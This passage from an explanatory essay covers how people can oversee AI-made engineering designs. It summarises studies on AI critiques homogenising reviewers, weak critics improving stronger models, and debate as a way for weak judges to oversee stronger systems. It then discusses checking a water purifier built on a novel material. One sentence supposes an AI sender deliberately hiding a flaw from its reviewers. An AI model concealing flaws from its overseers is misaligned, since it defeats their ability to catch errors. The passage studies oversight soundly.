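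People who read the same AI criticism can also lose their independence from each other. In a small trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four reviewers the same AI-written critique of a paper from a machine-learning conference. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean that the critique was good, or only that it influenced everyone in the same way, and one paper isn't enough to tell. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies in which it was hard to help human judges who knew that an AI was usually but not always right.

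A weaker critic can still help a stronger author. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), one AI model solved 71.7% of the problems from two years of a mathematics competition for school students, and a weaker model solved 40%. When the stronger model revised its answers after criticism from the weaker one, it solved 75%, which is only two more of the 60 problems. The stronger model was also trying to get the answers right, so the result is little evidence about a sender that is trying to hide a flaw.

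Oversight seems to get harder as the difference in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four games in which a weaker system had to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best of the four for a given difference in ability, but the success rate fell in all of them as the stronger system improved.

None of these experiments had people review an engineering design, so they are only indirect evidence about the village's purifier. They suggest that the engineers should write down their own judgment before they see the AI's, and ask the AI for measurements and calculations rather than a verdict.

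### New shapes and new physics

AI-made designs are easiest to check when they have an exact specification and a reliable model. Programs with formal proofs are the best example. Digital circuits come next, followed by pipes, brackets and pumps made of standard materials.

We can't reliably tell how hard a design is to check from how strange it looks. The radio chips from Princeton look random but rely on familiar physics. The purifier with the new porous material might look like an ordinary filter yet be much harder to check.

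If a design relies on a new physical principle, engineers don't know what to measure. They can test a reverse-osmosis membrane for tears, clogs and bacterial growth because they know it can fail in these ways. They have no list of known failures for a material that works on a new principle. They could collect the filtered water in a holding tank and block any that was too salty, but the tank's salt sensor would not detect an unknown poison.

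Engineers also can't tell how far a test result for the new material applies. To find out how a familiar plastic will age over ten years, they can heat it for a few weeks, because they know roughly how much faster its chemical reactions go at a higher temperature. Heating the new material might speed up its ageing, or cause damage that would never occur in normal use. A year of successful tests would then be good evidence that the material lasts a year, but only weak evidence that it will last ten.

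An AI that answers questions can help people close this gap. The engineers could ask it to explain the principle and to predict the results of small, sealed experiments that would come out differently if the explanation were wrong. Independent laboratories could then run those experiments and others they choose themselves. If the predictions kept proving correct, the principle would gradually become part of known physics, and the material would become easier to check. This could take years, especially for slow effects on health or the sea, but the village can use the purifier with the ordinary pump and membrane in the meantime.
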